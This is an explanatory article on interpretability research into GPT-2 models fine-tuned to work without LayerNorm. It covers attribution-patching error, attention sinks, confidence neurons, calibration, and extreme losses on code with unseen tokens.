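Activation patching compares two prompts. On the clean prompt the model gives the right answer, and on a corrupted version, for instance with the names swapped, it usually doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the output moves towards the clean answer. Each activation needs its own run, so testing the residual stream before each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks at 15 token positions takes 180 runs. Attribution patching estimates all 180 effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

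estimated effect = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation during the corrupted run. An estimate based on it is exact if everything between the activation and the output is linear, but can be far off otherwise.

Normalization looked like a major source of error in attribution patching because its Jacobian cancels any change along the current stream. Suppose the corrupted stream is (10, 0, 0, 0) and the clean stream is (0, 10, 0, 0), each with a scale of 5, and the output is the second entry of the normalized vector minus the first. Patching in the clean stream moves the output from −2 to 2, an effect of 4. Attribution patching estimates an effect of only 2, because the gradient reflects the increase in the second entry but not the decrease in the first. If the layer divided by a constant 5, the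 method would give the correct estimate of 4. Neel Nanda, who described attribution patching in 2023, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation on 480 prompts for indirect object identification, varying the names, places and objects but keeping the length and name positions fixed. They paired each prompt with versions covering every possible ordering of the names. They patched the residual stream before each block in the original GPT-2 Small, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model. Attribution patching is known to work badly at this location.

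For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The LN-free model therefore did very slightly worse on average, but the variation between layers was much larger than this average difference. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2026 conference version, reports the same conclusion.

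#### The remaining nonlinearities

Baroni and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Attention is an obvious candidate in this task, because swapping names changes where heads attend. Suppose a head attends to only two earlier positions, with scores of 3 and 0 on the corrupted prompt and 0 and 3 on the clean one. Its attention to the first position falls from 95.3 percent on the corrupted prompt to 4.7 percent on the clean one, a drop of about 91 percentage points. But the softmax is nearly flat at the corrupted scores, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 27 points. An MLP neuron that is firmly off in the corrupted run causes a similar error, because its gradient is close to zero even if the clean activation would turn it on.

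The result shows that, at least in this setting, a researcher can't expect better attribution patching simply from switching to an LN-free model. Normalization may still contribute error in an ordinary GPT-2, because the experiment measures only the net change, and removing normalization may have eliminated one error and enlarged another. In an LN-free model, a longer residual stream vector enters attention and the MLPs at its full length, so patching can push their inputs further from the point where the gradient was computed.

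The comparison covers only one task and the smallest GPT-2, and every patch made a large change by replacing the whole residual stream at one position. Replacing a single head's output is a much smaller change, and a gradient usually approximates the effects of small changes better. Nobody appears to have run the comparison on single heads, ordinary text or the larger LN-free models.

### Are the internals the same?

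The clearest internal difference is at the first token. With normalization, the length of the first token's stream in GPT-2 Medium jumps to about 3,600 at layer 3. In the LN-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. Baroni and colleagues measured this on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The fine-tuned control also has the jump, so fine-tuning on OpenWebText doesn't remove it.

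The auxiliary loss can't be the only cause, because the team saw the same change in experiments without it. A more basic reason is that a vector that long would give later components an oversized input if the scale is constant, so fine-tuning has to shorten it.

#### Attention sinks

Researchers have linked the first token's long vector to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of a head's attention even when its content has little to do with the prediction. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something, and attending to a sink has little effect on the output. Sinks may also keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar by limiting how much information the layers mix between tokens.

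Baroni and colleagues counted the heads in GPT-2 Medium that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention. The share fell from 55.3 percent in the original model (95 percent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 percent in the LN-free one (42.0 to 48.5), or from roughly 212 of the 384 heads to 174. They give no figure for the fine-tuned control, and fine-tuning alone could account for part of the drop.

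Most of the sinks therefore survived, although the first token's unusual length did not. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) helps explain this. In a model that normalizes the input to attention, a head can't respond to the length of a token's stream, because the division removes it. The paper shows that when a few entries of the stream are enormous, they dominate the scale, so normalization shrinks all the other entries and the head receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. A head can easily learn to target a constant vector. The extreme length contributes to the sink only because normalization turns it into a recognizable direction.

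*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes experiments that separate the length of a token's residual stream vector from the variance of its attention output. Scaling up an arbitrary token's stream did not turn it into an attention sink, but increasing the variance of its attention output did, as did preventing it from attending to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens receive averages over several positions, which reduces the variance; the average of ten unrelated vectors, for example, has a tenth of their variance.

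Removing normalization doesn't change this, since the first token still has no predecessors. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to every token, which gives attention heads another way to identify the first token. Either could sustain the attention sinks in the LN-free model, but Baroni and colleagues didn't test which does. They conclude only that the relation between length and sinks is complex.

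A similar sink rate in the two models is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. A head in the original may respond to the direction that normalization produces from an extreme vector, while the same head in the LN-free model may rely on position. Findings about how sinks arise in the LN-free model therefore need to be checked in the original. Findings about how a late head copies a name are more likely to carry over, if the head's attention to the first token has little effect on the result.

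#### Features that stayed alike

Other internal features changed less. The same neurons still have the weights of confidence neurons, although they no longer affect confidence. In the experiment on indirect objects, attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in all three models, which suggests that information about the names passes through similar layers and positions. This comparison is coarse because patching the whole residual stream doesn't identify which heads carried the information, so two models could give similar results while using different heads.

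### Is the behaviour the same?

Models without LayerNorm tend to be more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 17 tokens to an even choice among about 13.

Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Baroni and colleagues therefore measured the expected calibration error, the average absolute difference between a model's confidence in its predictions and the share of them that are correct. The preprint gives 0.0019 for the original GPT-2 Medium, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate is far outside that interval, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. The LN-free model's error is 0.034, with an interval of 0.033 to 0.035. With the misprint corrected, this is about 1.8 times the original model's error, rather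 than the 18 times implied by the printed figure.

The paper gives these two figures for the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 XL, and comparing against that control changes the conclusion. It doesn't give them for the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Medium.

| GPT-2 XL, filtered Pile | Original | Fine-tuned control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
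| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The LN-free GPT-2 XL is more confident than the original but less confident than the control, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain its lower entropy. Its calibration is still slightly worse than the control's. Baroni and colleagues write that all their LN-free models are significantly overconfident, but that description fits GPT-2 Medium much better than XL.

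#### Where the overconfidence comes from

The disabled confidence neurons are one likely cause of the LN-free model's overconfidence. To measure their effect, the team ablated the three strongest in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small. The control's entropy then matched the LN-free model's, at about 2.785, but the LN-free model's loss remained about 0.06 higher. The team took this as a sign that the overconfidence has more complex causes.

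Alternatively, losing these neurons could account for the whole change in average confidence in GPT-2 Small, since the entropies matched. The remaining 0.06 is nearly the entire loss gap between the LN-free model and its control, so it reflects worse predictions, which the neurons don't explain. A model that is equally confident but right less often is also overconfident, even if nothing else has changed its confidence.

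Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and the MLPs may handle uncertainty less well when the size of their input varies. Another possible explanation is the missing limit on the stream's length that Kanavalau and colleagues described. The question was still open in April 2026, when *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* listed it for follow-up work.

A researcher who needs better average calibration can divide all the logits by a constant slightly above 1, chosen on separate text. This preserves the ranking of the tokens and the linear readout, but it would not restore the confidence neurons' ability to lower the model's confidence on some tokens and not on others.

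#### Three sequences that break GPT-2 XL

Average loss can hide much worse failures on a small fraction of tokens. On a 10.2-million-token sample of The Pile, mean loss is 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL and 130.2 for the LN-free version. The median rises only from 1.01 to 1.09, and the range containing 99.9 percent of the losses ends at 43.0 for the original and 48.6 for the LN-free model.

Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 sequences. One contains a court opinion, and the other two contain Go and C++ code. Some tokens in these sequences have losses of up to about 5 million. If the three sequences have 1,024 tokens each, their average loss must be around 400,000 to raise the overall mean to 130.

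All three contain characters that never occurred in the fine-tuning text. The team compared a million samples each from The Pile and OpenWebText and listed the tokens found only in The Pile. The most frequent was the tab, which occurred 4.3 million times, followed by a double line break, the non-breaking space and the carriage return. The list also included the form feed, which marks a page break in the court opinion. Fine-tuning adapted the model to work without normalization only on text that lacked these tokens.

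Missing training data can't be the whole explanation, because the control was trained on the same data and had a mean loss of 2.47 on the same sample. Normalization protects against this kind of failure by fixing the length of the final vector at √d, which is 40 for GPT-2 XL, where d is 1,600. Ignoring biases, two tokens' logits can then differ by at most 40 times the distance between their unembedding rows. If no two rows were more than 10 apart, no logit gap could exceed 400 and no loss could exceed about 411. An LN-free model has no such limit, so an unusually long final vector can produce a gap of millions.

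A single unfamiliar token doesn't always cause the failure. In the Go code, the first tab had a loss of 51, but the losses returned to an ordinary range for well over a hundred tokens. They jumped to about 600,000 at the start of a later function and stayed extremely high. Later tokens may have copied an oversized vector through attention, though the paper doesn't trace the cause inside the model. It points to particular combinations of tokens, especially after a line break.

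The other sizes don't fail this badly, but GPT-2 Large has a milder form of the same problem. The table gives each LN-free model's loss minus its fine-tuned control's loss, first on the full sample and then after Baroni and colleagues removed every sequence with a token missing from OpenWebText.

| Model | Gap on The Pile | Gap on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.034 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 0.083 | 0.063 |
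| Large | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| XL | 127.8 | 0.017 |

The filter removes nearly all of the gap for Large. It is reasonable for comparing the models on familiar text, but it removes much of the code and formatted text on which an LN-free model is least reliable. Most results for these models come from filtered text, so they don't cover such inputs. Anyone who uses the models should search their own prompts for the missing tokens, including the double line break, and look at the largest losses as well as the mean.

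### A model worth studying or a proxy

Heimersheim proposed in 2024 that the LN-free GPT-2 small should replace the original as a model organism, a small system that researchers study to learn how language models work in general. The argument is that nobody yet fully understands any capable language model, so understanding a slightly altered GPT-2 would be a major success. For this purpose, the LN-free model has to be a competent language model, but its internals don't have to match the original's.

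The case for using a model without normalization as a proxy for the original is weaker. Heimersheim wrote that it was unknown whether findings would transfer to the original, but was encouraged by earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into recognizable features. That work had found that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model made from it. The parallel is loose, because turning a base model into a chat model leaves its normalization layers in place. Baroni and colleagues also allow this use, but advise caution because the two models have similar rather than identical internals.

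Heimersheim also concluded that, since fine-tuning can remove normalization with little loss in performance, freezing the scale in an ordinary model probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The confidence neurons are an exception, so the conclusion shouldn't be applied to questions about confidence.

#### Objections about generalization and faithfulness

Early readers asked whether removing normalization might harm generalization or otherwise measurably damage the model. Heimersheim had noticed that the removal raised the loss more on The Pile than on OpenWebText, which could mean that the model generalizes worse to unfamiliar text. The reply was that it also brought the two losses closer together, so the evidence was unclear. The XL result from 2025 strengthens the objection by showing that typical losses on unfamiliar text can look fine even when the model fails completely on a few sequences.

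One reader predicted that confidence neurons would disappear with enough fine-tuning and asked whether the model could still regulate its confidence. The neurons kept their weights, but calibration got worse, so the concern about regulating confidence was justified.

Another suggestion is distillation, which means training the LN-free model to match the original's probabilities for every token, not only to predict the correct one. This would directly penalize the LN-free model for being more confident than the original, so it might well improve calibration. It would not guarantee that the two models work the same way internally, since different computations can give the same probabilities. Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues report trying it.

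#### Studies that use these models

Few published studies have built on LN-free models so far. Heimersheim mentioned in 2024 that two researchers were already using them, but cited only personal correspondence. Baroni and colleagues left it to future work to test whether removing LN helps methods for finding circuits.

The clearest later use is by Somani, whose solver-checked explanations of small circuits are about the LN-free model itself, so they don't depend on how closely it resembles the original. But the model's outputs did have to match before and after Somani folded the constants into the weights. A first comparison in 16-bit arithmetic showed a large discrepancy, which turned out to be rounding error. After Somani folded in 64-bit precision and compared in 32-bit, no logit differed by more than 0.00007 and the top token always agreed. Anyone who folds an LN-free model should check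 it at high precision for the same reason.

No one appears to have published a measurement of self-repair in an LN-free model, or a comparison of its circuits with those of the original. LN-free models are well suited to testing self-repair because they rule out rescaling. One could zero-ablate the three name mover heads in the LN-free GPT-2 small, measure how much the eight known backups increase their contributions, and compare the result with the same ablation in the original and in the fine-tuned control, each with live and with frozen scales.

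If the backups responded alike in the frozen-scale control and the LN-free model, the proxy would have passed a test on a well-understood circuit. If they responded in the control but not in the LN-free model, the removal procedure would be the likely cause, through the auxiliary loss, the missing normalization, or both. A difference between the original and the control would point to fine-tuning. Without the control, a researcher could easily blame normalization for a change caused by 300 steps of fine-tuning on OpenWebText.
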